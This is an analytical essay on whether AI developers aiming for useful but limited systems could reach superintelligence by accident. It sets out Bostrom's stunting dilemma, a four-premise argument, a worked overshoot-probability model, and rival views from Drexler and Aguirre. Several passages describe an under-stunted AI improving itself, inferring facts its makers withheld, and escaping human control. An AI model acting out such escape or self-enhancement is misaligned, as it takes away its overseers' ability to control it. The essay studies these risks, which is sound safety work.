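# Whether superintelligence could be reached by accident from useful but limited AI

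## The question and the terms it needs

According to an old argument in AI safety, a useful artificial intelligence may require nearly as many resources as a superintelligent one, so a developer who aims for the first could reach the second by accident. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a closely related dilemma in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI that its makers have deliberately limited may be too weak to be useful, or still strong enough to be dangerous.

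A laboratory might want a system that can do useful medical research and nothing beyond that. Its first attempts are too weak to help, so the staff add chips, train for longer and improve their methods until the system proposes experiments worth running. They would like to stay near that point. They need to know how much further they could go by accident, through a misjudged training run or a method that works better than expected, before they had a system they could not control. If that margin were a factor of a million, they would have room for a good deal of carelessness, but they would have almost none if it were a factor of three.

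Two thresholds make the question precise. The useful threshold (U) is the smallest amount of a resource at which a system does useful work. The superintelligence threshold (S) is the smallest amount at which a system far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. The ratio S/U is the resource gap, which people usually state in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, with invented figures, if U were 10^25 arithmetic operations and S were 10^28, the gap would be three orders of magnitude. Overshoot means reaching S while aiming for a point below it.

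S is a level of ability, but the laboratory is worried about control. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre connects the two by arguing that superhuman general-purpose AI of the kind companies now pursue would be inherently uncontrollable. Someone who rejects that view can still ask how wide the gap is. A system might also escape control well below S.

### Superintelligence and its three forms

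Bostrom's book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) adopts this definition. Bostrom's earlier short essay of the same title as the book, *Superintelligence* (2009), uses a stricter comparison, requiring the system to vastly outperform the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. Intelligence in this sense includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain.

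*Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky's reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, ranks performance within a single domain. The scale runs from subhuman through par-human to weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) and optimal (impossible to improve on). A superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The scale includes "optimal" to cover cases like noughts and crosses, where a careful child can already force a draw and no amount of intelligence will do better.

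The US government now uses the term much more loosely. In September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that rebranded AI as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, as The News International reported in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). That label covers even ordinary chatbots, which do not meet Bostrom's definition.

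Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain. According to a passage from his book in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reader's notes, an emulation running at ten thousand times biological speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed would contain about four and a half years of thinking. At a million times biological speed, the emulation would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

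A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. It does best on work that can be divided into parts, and it improves as members are added or better organised. Companies are the closest familiar comparison, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group, as AISafety.info notes in *Are corporations superintelligent*.

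A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a human, and its thinking is vastly better in quality. It can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, no matter how many work on them or for how long. The usual analogy is the difference between humans and other animals.

The forms differ in what they do well. *Superintelligence 5*, an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side are only a bit quicker than one. Bostrom thinks the differences matter less in the long run, because a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the others.

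The differences between speed, collective and quality superintelligence matter a good deal to a developer who wants to limit an AI. Faster hardware moves a system towards the speed form, and running more copies moves it towards the collective form, while quality depends heavily on how the system learned and what it learned from. Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that an AI with its hardware capped at human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

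### What "useful but limited" means

A useful but limited system is one at or above U and below S. Aguirre's terms help divide this wide range. Human-competitive general-purpose AI performs a broad range of tasks at about the level of an average person. Expert-competitive AI performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with significant but limited autonomy. Full AGI (artificial general intelligence) performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. No single person can do that. The nearest human equivalent is a large group of leading experts working together, and superintelligence would exceed even that.

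AI systems can also be limited in different ways. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is extremely good at one narrow task. Other systems have broad knowledge but leave every action to the user. Aguirre recommends what the essay calls Tool AI, which can be very capable as long as no single system combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. The argument about accidents mainly concerns general systems that stay limited only because their makers stopped adding resources. Unlike a larger chess program, which will play better chess, a larger general-purpose model may acquire abilities that its makers neither planned nor predicted.

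### The resources a developer can vary

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Aguirre put it at about 10^25 to 10^26 for the leading models of early 2025. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task, and it can vary enormously for the same model. Aguirre estimates that o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, used 10^21 to 10^22 operations on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, an abstract reasoning test whose puzzles take competent people 10 to 100 seconds each. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. By these estimates, o3 could use as much computation on a few thousand puzzles as it took to train GPT-4.

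A model's memory covers its weights (the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers that make it up), the text it can keep in view at one time, and any outside storage it can consult. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite the classic finding that people hold about seven items in working memory, but estimate that the brain could store up to 10^15 bits over the long term.

The remaining resources are data and algorithms. Data means the text, code, images and other material that a model learns from, and both its quality and its quantity matter. Algorithms are the methods of training and running the model. Better data or algorithms reduce the computation required, and more computation can sometimes make up for weaker data or algorithms, so U and S are never fixed amounts of one resource. A statement such as "S lies at 10^28 operations" is incomplete without details of the algorithms, the data and the amount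 of inference compute.

### How a model is made and used

The first stage is pretraining. The developer starts with a network whose weights are random and a very large body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program feeds the network a passage, and for each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and computes an error score called the loss. It then works backwards through the network to find which small changes to the weights would have made the true token more likely, and makes those changes. It repeats this a huge number of times, and the resulting network is the base model.

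Text contains traces of many different tasks, so a network that predicts it well has to pick up some competence at those tasks, even though predicting text sounds like a narrow skill. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this process as the main source of a modern system's intelligence and says that developers' other methods mostly harness that intelligence.

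A base model continues text and does not reliably follow requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant that gives answers or an agent that also takes actions. Developers first train it on examples of good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly graded behaviour more likely. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so the model can practise at great length without a human grader. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the reinforcement learning stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless.

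When a model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed and it produces its output token by token. Developers can let it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They can also give it tools, such as web search or the ability to run programs, and connect several copies of it with software known as scaffolding or a harness. In one simple arrangement, one copy proposes several solutions to a problem, a second checks them and a third combines the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge.

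Elicitation means bringing out abilities that a model already has, whether by prompting, tools, more inference compute or further training. Its effects are hard to separate from those of post-training. The research organisation Epoch AI observed in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that when the first "reasoning" models appeared in late 2024, developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and had models generate reasoning tokens, all within a few months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, Aguirre reports scores of 56% for GPT-4o, which lacked these changes, and 88% for o3. Human experts average 70%.

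### Effective compute and pretraining loss

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a training run uses C operations, and its method is *a* times as efficient as some reference method, the effective compute is *a* × C. A method that reaches the same performance as the reference with half the operations has *a* = 2. A laboratory that switches from the reference method to this one and also triples its operations multiplies its effective compute by six, an increase of about 0.8 orders of magnitude. Researchers estimate *a* by comparing methods on some measure of performance, and the estimate can change with the measure and the size of the run.

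The adjustment matters in practice. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Those models therefore stayed within the range that Aguirre had given for their much weaker predecessors, and a count of raw operations would have shown little or no change.

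Pretraining loss approaches progress from the other side, by measuring what the base model can do. It is the average error in predicting text that the model has not seen, and lower is better. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token *t*, given all the tokens before it).

Raschka illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and, using invented probabilities, the model gives "really" a probability of 1/8 after "I", then "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. In base-2 logarithms, the three errors are 3, 1 and 2 bits, which average 2 bits. In natural logarithms, which developers generally use, the average is 1.39. Researchers call this average cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity, which is 4 here. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice among four equally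 likely tokens.

Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the error in bits is also the minimum space needed to store the text so that anyone with the same model can recover it exactly. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, which is why Pachocki and Kaplan both speak of compression.

Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) raises the tokenization problem in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI kept the text constant by testing 13 of its base models on one fixed set of held-out material from its own codebase. The results can show how OpenAI's models changed over time, but comparing them with another company's models would require running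 the same test on those models.

Loss also doesn't capture anything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

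### Where AI stands in December 2026

Current systems are well past the threshold for usefulness. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks, was 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without the reasoning methods. AI systems have also improved in mathematics and cybersecurity, and they have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic also has three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the newest scores well above the company's best public model. The public systems still have odd gaps. Willison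 (2026) quotes a reviewer who asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for a video game. The model could manage a large group of subordinate agents on long tasks, yet two hours into this one it stopped to ask which of two obscure file names an internal process used. Such a system does useful work but is not strongly superhuman in every field, so it lies between U and S. The dispute is over which additional resources, and how much of them, such systems would need to reach S.

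## The argument, premise by premise

No single text states the whole argument. Its central dilemma comes from Bostrom's book, and later writers added that nobody knows where the danger begins and that limits on hardware may not be enough.

### Where the argument comes from

Bostrom uses "stunting" to mean deliberately limiting an AI's faculties, hardware or information. In *Superintelligence* (pp. 135–136), he discusses it as one of several ways to control an AI by restricting what it can do. A developer might run the system on slow chips, give it little memory or withhold information from it. All of these measures make the system less useful, and too much stunting leaves only ordinary "dumb software". But if the AI is stunted too little, it may be clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent, and Bostrom thinks it could then go on to dominate the world.

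A heavily stunted system falls below U. The trouble Bostrom describes begins once a system can improve itself, which might happen well below S. The system could then reach S without any further decision by the developer.

The dilemma is serious only if the safe range is narrow. Doctors can also give too much or too little of a drug, but this is seldom a problem when the range of safe doses is wide. Bostrom gives no figure for the range for AI, but he thinks mistakes would be hard to correct. According to a summary of the chapter published by IEET, an emerging-technology think tank, he holds that developers must have their controls in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over them.

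Restricting information may not help as much as it appears to. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent AI that has only facts about peptide chemistry. It might still infer a good deal about human science and society from which facts its makers included and how they must have obtained them. He therefore advises against relying on such limits as the main safeguard. He sees more use for hardware limits during development, when they could slow an AI's gains and let its makers test it at several levels of ability. But limiting one system doesn't limit others, and somebody else's unrestricted AI could set off an intelligence explosion a little later.

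In 2015 a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, asked why anyone would build a superintelligence and then devise elaborate restraints for it. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* proposes building an AI at human level or slightly above, since developers control the computer and can give it slower processors, less memory or a smaller neural network. The contributor concedes that this could be difficult. Nobody knows how much computing power is enough, or where "above human level" ends and "dangerous superintelligence" begins. The simplest remedy in the post is to run the AI repeatedly, with more computing power each time, until it solves the problem. (The contributor prefers a different one, which penalises the AI for the computing power it uses.)

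The simple remedy can work even if the developer doesn't know where S lies. Suppose that each run uses *k* times as much computing power as the last, that nothing else changes, and that the developer stops at the first success. The last failed run was below U, so the successful one must use less than *k* × U. It can reach S only if *k* is larger than S/U. A developer who doubles the computing power each time is therefore safe whenever S is more than twice U.

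That reasoning fails if the AI can acquire resources for itself, or if the developer doesn't recognise the first success or carries on after it. AI companies did carry on, and their current systems are well past U. One commenter on the post foresaw this, doubting that a company able to build an extremely powerful AI would stop at a merely powerful one. Another thought that nobody would pay for a superintelligence in the foreseeable future, which misjudged the industry's ambitions.

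In 2018, Trazzi and Yampolskiy argued that an AGI could become superintelligent and escape human control unless its makers limit both its hardware and its software. They thought a cap on operations per second would not be enough. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and nothing guarantees that the brain's methods are the most efficient ones, so an AI with as many operations per second as the brain might use them much more efficiently.

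They also argue that writing down the limits of human thought completely is "AI-hard", which means roughly that anyone who could do it could also solve any problem that humans can collectively solve. A developer who wanted to stop exactly at human level would then need something like a finished human-level AI to locate that level. But a developer who only wants to stay well below S can make do with a rough boundary. Their admission that a system under such heavy constraints might not have general intelligence at all is more awkward for the proposal, because the system would then be the dumb software of Bostrom's dilemma.

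### The four premises

Put together, these ideas make an argument with four premises:

1. Some resource that developers can adjust governs general ability.
2. The ratio S/U is small.
3. Nobody can locate S in advance.
4. Progress comes in steps, or with errors, as large as the margin that remains below S.

Premise 1 puts U and S on the same scale. Without it, "a bit more" of something would not take a system from one towards the other. The reference entry *Limited AGI* (Yudkowsky 2017) gives a reason to believe it. An AGI would use the same general machinery to think about cars and planes, rather than a handmade module for each, so its makers couldn't simply set the two abilities at different levels. If developers could set each ability separately, they might build an AI that is brilliant at chemistry but has no talent for persuasion, and the total amount of compute would matter much less.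 The reading-group instalment *Superintelligence 13* leaves open whether the many separate capabilities of an AI would make the right amount of stunting easier or harder to find.

The nearest thing to a published estimate for premise 2 is in Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson considered an AI that could readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value in 2020, and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train one that could perform all of them as well as a human professional. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, and he thought anything from about one to about eight was plausible.

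That range starts above U and ends below S. An AI that does a fifth of all cognitive work is far more than minimally useful, and one that only equals human professionals is not yet superintelligent. The full distance from U to S should therefore be larger than Davidson's figure, so his best guess counts against premise 2. The evidence behind the guess is thin, however. One consideration, recounted in the Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, is that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by less than an AI would have to improve to go from doing 20% of human jobs to doing all of them. This suggests a gap wider than the two orders of magnitude between those models, but gives little indication of how much wider.

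A large S/U would also be less reassuring now than when AI was barely useful, because developers have already crossed part of the gap. Their remaining margin is the distance between their latest system and S.

Premise 3 is easier to support, at least in a moderate form. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a model that forecasts several milestones, including the full automation of coding and, later, superintelligence. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that changing one poorly known input could move that model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The input describes whether growth in the length of task an AI can complete will keep accelerating. Automated coding is much closer to what present systems do than superintelligence is, so S should be even harder to place.

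Testing each new model may narrow the uncertainty, but METR's staff reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Still, a developer doesn't need to know S exactly. Someone who knew only that S lay between 10^28 and 10^31 operations with a given set of methods could work safely at 10^26.

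Premise 4 covers both planned and unplanned jumps. A planned jump might be training a new model with ten times the effective compute of the last one. An unplanned jump happens when a training run produces a system much stronger than its makers expected.

Bostrom describes how such a surprise could develop unnoticed. He imagines an AI that has a collection of specialised techniques and a general reasoner. The AI uses the specialised techniques as long as they give better answers, so improvements to the general reasoner don't affect its results. Its makers see no progress and conclude that the system is hard to improve. Then the general reasoner overtakes the specialised techniques, and the whole system's performance starts to climb quickly, although nobody is working harder on it.

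Davidson's model assumes instead that ability improves continuously with research effort. Even so, a developer can make a large gain in one step by spending much more money at once. Davidson points out that if AGI is easy to build, the largest training runs will still be using a small share of the world's AI chips when AI starts to have a large economic effect, so developers could increase that share very quickly. The gap would also tend to be smaller in that case. Premises 2 and 4 are therefore likely to be true together, and treating them as independent underestimates the risk.

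The premises support different conclusions, and a person can accept one without accepting the rest. If S is reachable at all, premise 1 alone implies that adding resources to a useful system would eventually produce a superintelligent one. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the safe range is narrow, as Bostrom's dilemma requires. Premises 1 and 3 together imply that developers can't tell how much room they have left, though they might have plenty.

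The conclusion that a developer could reach S by accident depends on premises 1 and 4, plus either 2 or 3. If the gap is narrow and training runs often miss their targets, a developer could overshoot even while knowing exactly where S is. If the gap is wide but S is very uncertain, a developer could choose a target that seems safe and find that it was above S. A developer who knows that the gap is wide and roughly where it ends can allow for large errors by aiming low.

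### The chance of overshoot in an invented example

A simple calculation shows how the size of the gap and the uncertainty work together. All the figures for the developer here are invented. Suppose the developer has a best estimate of S, and that the uncertainty around it follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. This means there is about a 68% chance that the true S is within a factor of 3.2 of the estimate. Suppose also, for now, that training runs hit their targets exactly. Then

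chance of overshoot = Φ(−*m*/σ),

where *m* is the margin between the target and the best estimate of S, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

If the gap is three orders of magnitude, the developer might aim two orders above U, at a hundred times the minimum useful resource. That leaves a margin of one order of magnitude, or two standard deviations, and a 2.3% chance of overshoot. If the gap is only one order of magnitude, the developer might aim half an order above U. That leaves a margin of half an order, or one standard deviation, and a 16% chance of overshoot, about seven times as high.

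The developer with the narrow gap could bring the risk of overshoot back to 2.3% by aiming at U. But training runs don't hit their targets exactly, and if they were as likely to fall short as to go over, half of the runs aimed at U would produce nothing useful. In this case, Bostrom's dilemma is a choice between a sizeable risk of overshoot and a sizeable risk of wasting the training run.

Errors in hitting the target add to the risk. If they are independent of the uncertainty about S and have a standard deviation of τ, √(σ² + τ²) replaces σ in the formula. The table gives some results, with every quantity except the last in orders of magnitude.

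| Gap (best estimate) | Target above U | Uncertainty about S (σ) | Error in hitting target (τ) | Chance of overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 24% |

The last two rows have the same result because the margin and both kinds of error are twice as large in the final row. A gap of three orders of magnitude can therefore be as dangerous as a gap of one if the developer's knowledge and control are poor enough.

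They may well be that bad. Davidson's plausible range for his own gap covers seven orders of magnitude. If that range contains 95% of the probability, the standard deviation is about 1.8 orders of magnitude, and using that figure in the first row raises the chance of overshoot from 2.3% to 29%. A developer who already has a useful system should know more than Davidson could in 2023, but would have to know much more to justify a standard deviation of 0.5.

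The risk also continues as developers raise their targets. If the developer in the first row reaches the target safely, learns nothing else about S, and then adds another half an order of magnitude, that step has a 14% chance of crossing S.

The normal distribution is only a convenience. It gives some probability to S lying below U, which makes no sense, and very little to errors of several standard deviations. Underestimating the chance of large errors is the more serious fault, since nobody has measured S and a best estimate could be badly wrong.

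### Four gaps that people confuse

"The gap" between useful and superintelligent AI can mean a difference in ability, resources, calendar time or research effort. These differences can be very different sizes, and people often don't say which one they mean.

The gap in ability is the difference between what the two systems can do, and it has no natural unit. Bostrom's chart that places a village idiot almost next to Einstein is about this gap. The resource gap is S/U. A small increase in resources could change ability a lot, or a huge increase could hardly change it, so evidence about one gap doesn't settle the size of the other.

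The gap in calendar time is how long the crossing takes. If the resource grows at a steady rate,

time = log10(S/U) ÷ growth in orders of magnitude per year.

Davidson uses the same calculation for his gap between 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks. Crossing four orders of magnitude at an average of 0.5 a year takes eight years, if human investment drives all the growth. A more careful simulation, still without help from AI, gave about twelve years, and letting AI automate part of the work reduced that to about five. All three estimates assume the same gap of four orders of magnitude. When Davidson also varied his assumptions, the median was about three years.

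A fast move from human-level to superhuman AI is a reason to worry, but it is poor evidence that the two levels require similar resources. Trazzi and Yampolskiy observe that Go programs went from strong amateur to superhuman play within months, and take this as a sign that AI tends to pass human level quickly. The speed depended partly on how much hardware and effort the developers added along the way. Without those figures, the example doesn't show how close the two levels were in the resources they required.

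The number of training runs may matter more for accidents than the number of years. A developer who increases effective compute by four orders of magnitude in one year, through runs that each increase it tenfold, has three chances to stop and test before the last run. At a rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, an increase of one order of magnitude would take two years, but the developer might make it in a single run at the end of that period, with no intermediate model to test.

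Research effort is the work people or AI systems must do to find the necessary methods. Bostrom relates it to ability with a simple expression:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom imagines that one missing idea holds up human-level AI for a long time. When somebody has the idea, the system might jump from below human level to far above it. The gap in ability would be enormous, but the final piece of research might be small and the developer might not need any extra chips. The jump would then take no extra raw compute but count as a very large increase in effective compute, which includes better algorithms, so whether the gap is "small" depends on the measure.

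### What "by accident" means

A laboratory overshoots only if it was aiming below S. If it trains a model that it expects to be superintelligent, and gets one, the result may be a disaster but isn't overshoot. There are three main ways a developer could cross S without deciding to.

In the simplest case, a training run produces a stronger model than the developer forecast. Suppose tests on small models suggest that a new method will help as much as tripling the compute, but at full size it helps as much as a tenfold increase. The finished model is then half an order of magnitude further along than the developer planned. In the invented example, that would have used up the whole margin of the developer with the narrow gap.

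A model could also cross S through elicitation. A developer may test a finished model, find it well below S and release it, and people may then discover better ways to use it that take it past S. This would happen after training had ended, and the person responsible might not work for the developer. Bostrom gives a related example of a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old child, but so fast that it masters the Library of Congress within weeks. It becomes at least weakly superintelligent through what it has read, with no change to its design. Today's models have less to gain from such reading because they already learn from enormous amounts of text during pretraining.

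A developer can also set a useful system to work on better algorithms, then use them to build a better system that does the next round of research. Staff may approve every round without intending the final result. Davidson's best guess was that this process would take AI from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year. He reasoned that AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, at a time when algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year.

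An obvious objection is that leading companies are aiming for superintelligence on purpose. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, writes that people will be able to use "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within a few years, and that Meta wants to give everyone access to it. He set out this plan in August 2026 (Mion 2026, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). Some of his examples, such as personal assistants and patient tutors, might not need a system above S. But his stated goal is the same outcome that, according to the argument, would be an unfortunate mistake.

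The objection is right that it would be odd to say a company reached superintelligence by accident after announcing that it was trying to. But the company could still reach it sooner than it expected and before it was prepared. It might plan to build superintelligence in 2030, after testing its safeguards, and find that a model it trained in 2027 for ordinary commercial work is already superintelligent. That would be an accident even though the company had always intended to build superintelligence.

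In a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2015) also treated readiness as the main concern. He warned that AI might reach the threshold of rapid, open-ended self-improvement "before we are prepared" to manage what followed. This applies equally to developers who want to cross that threshold and those who would rather avoid it.

OpenAI's position in late 2026 shows why the distinction matters in practice. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This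 plan depends on knowing roughly how capable the next system will be. If premises 3 and 4 are true, a laboratory could prepare safeguards for one level of ability and produce a system at a much higher one.

The objection still weakens the argument somewhat. Bostrom's dilemma is strongest against developers who think they are safe because they want only a modest, useful system, and there may be few such developers at the frontier. *Superintelligence 13* also notes that somebody else's unconstrained AI can overtake one that its makers keep under control. A careful developer's margin below S does not stop a rival from building superintelligence deliberately.

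## Whether there is a single line to cross

In Premise 1, general ability is a single quantity that rises with resources, and U and S are two points on that scale. But real systems are good at some things and bad at others. If their abilities are uneven enough, no single amount of compute turns a useful system into a dangerous one, and a developer has to worry about several lines.

### Whether general ability has a unit

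Nobody can say what a unit of general ability would be. Temperature has a unit, since going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 21. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI works like this. Someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who answers four, but it would be silly to call them 50% better. Lewis applies the same reasoning to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. The time horizon was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would have added more ability than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

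This weakens premise 1 less than it might seem to, because the gap S/U is a ratio of resources, and compute has a unit. An anaesthetist can find the dose that puts a patient to sleep without a unit of sleepiness, as long as a larger dose reliably makes the patient sleepier. Similarly, a developer could place U and S on a scale of compute by checking which systems pass an agreed test, as long as abilities rise together when compute rises.

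Lewis accepts that models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others, which supports premise 1 to some extent. A single score can rank people fairly well because human minds resemble one another, and the same is true of language models. But the pattern of abilities differs between the two groups, and a ranking that suits people works poorly for models. For example, an employer can assume that a brilliant mathematician will understand a simple request, but a model that is brilliant at mathematics may not. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a way to avoid the single score by profiling each model across 18 dimensions.

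Unevenness also changes the size of the resource gap. Suppose that a system becomes useful in field *i* at a resource level *u*ᵢ, and far exceeds the best humans in that field at *s*ᵢ. Then

U = the smallest of the *u*ᵢ, and S = the largest of the *s*ᵢ.

U depends on the easiest useful job for AI, and S on the hardest field, although Bostrom's definition covers "virtually all" domains, so one could leave out a few of the hardest. The more AI's abilities vary across fields, the further apart U and S will be, which counts against premise 2. This variation also means that a system can spend a long time far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others.

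### Superintelligence as a collection of services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very advanced AI doesn't have to be one mind with one level of ability. Developers build AI systems to perform particular tasks, such as translating a document or designing an engine part, which Drexler calls services. As developers automate more tasks, these services cover more of what people can do, until together they perform at a superintelligent level. He describes general intelligence as the capacity to develop new services on demand. Agents that act in the world are one kind of product, and in his view progress doesn't depend on them.

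The proposal relies on separating learning from competence. A person who learns a trade has both the ability to learn and the finished skill, but an AI developer can keep the learning in the laboratory and give customers a product that only does the job. Drexler's example is a translation system, which may need broad knowledge of the world to choose the right word and may translate better than any human, but still only translates. Yudkowsky argues that a general AI would think about cars and planes with the same machinery. In response, Drexler can accept that the knowledge is general but deny that the system must be able to act on all of it.

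If Drexler is right, a developer who puts more compute into a translation service gets a better translation service. AI could still improve itself quickly, because developers also automate AI research tasks, but the improvement would happen across many tools and teams instead of inside one opaque agent. Drexler expects that by the time self-modifying agents become easy to build, people will already have superintelligent services that they could use to manage those agents.

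The services view allows for a different accident. A collection of services could become superintelligent in Bostrom's collective sense even though no single developer had built anything alarming, and whoever added the last important service might not realize its significance. Drexler also warns that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower bad actors. He leaves for further study what conditions would stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

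The services view has done poorly so far as a forecast. The leading companies sell general models, and one customer may use a model for translation while another runs the same model for hours as an agent. The software around the models keeps some of the structure Drexler described. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), for instance, tests research skill by having one model design experiments and a separate coding agent carry them out. But anyone with access to a general model can change that division of labour. Drexler also meant the services view partly as a recommendation, which a company could still follow.

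### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre keeps the idea of a dangerous region but gives it three dimensions: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Tool AI can be high in one or two of these and still be controllable. Aguirre thinks that humans are so effective because they combine all three, and that an AI with the same combination at or above the level of top experts could replace people wholesale.

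On this account, an accident requires a system to be past all three lines at once. How easily a developer could cross each line unintentionally depends on where the corresponding property comes from.

Intelligence behaves much as premise 1 describes. A bigger training run or a better method raises it, and the developer can misjudge by how much.

A system's generality comes from its training data. A network trained to predict every kind of text will become broad even if its developer didn't intend it, and the large companies crossed this line into generality years ago. A network trained only on protein structures will not learn law or politics, however much compute it has. A developer who starts with narrow data is therefore unlikely to cross the line by accident, but one who starts with a general base model has already crossed it.

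Autonomy looks most like a deliberate decision, because somebody has to give the system tools, permissions and time to run. In March 2025 Aguirre judged that autonomy was lagging and that major companies were putting vast resources into it, so most of the progress toward it has been intentional. But withholding tools and permissions doesn't remove a system's ability to carry out long tasks, which comes from training. A customer can add the tools and permissions later with a few pages of software, so a company could release what it regards as a tool and other people could turn it into an agent.

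In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives reasons to expect the market to stop short of full autonomy. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and they may feel the same about AI. On a large and important task, a person with excellent AI tools might also do nearly as well as an autonomous system with the same abilities, because the short delay to consult a tool hardly matters.

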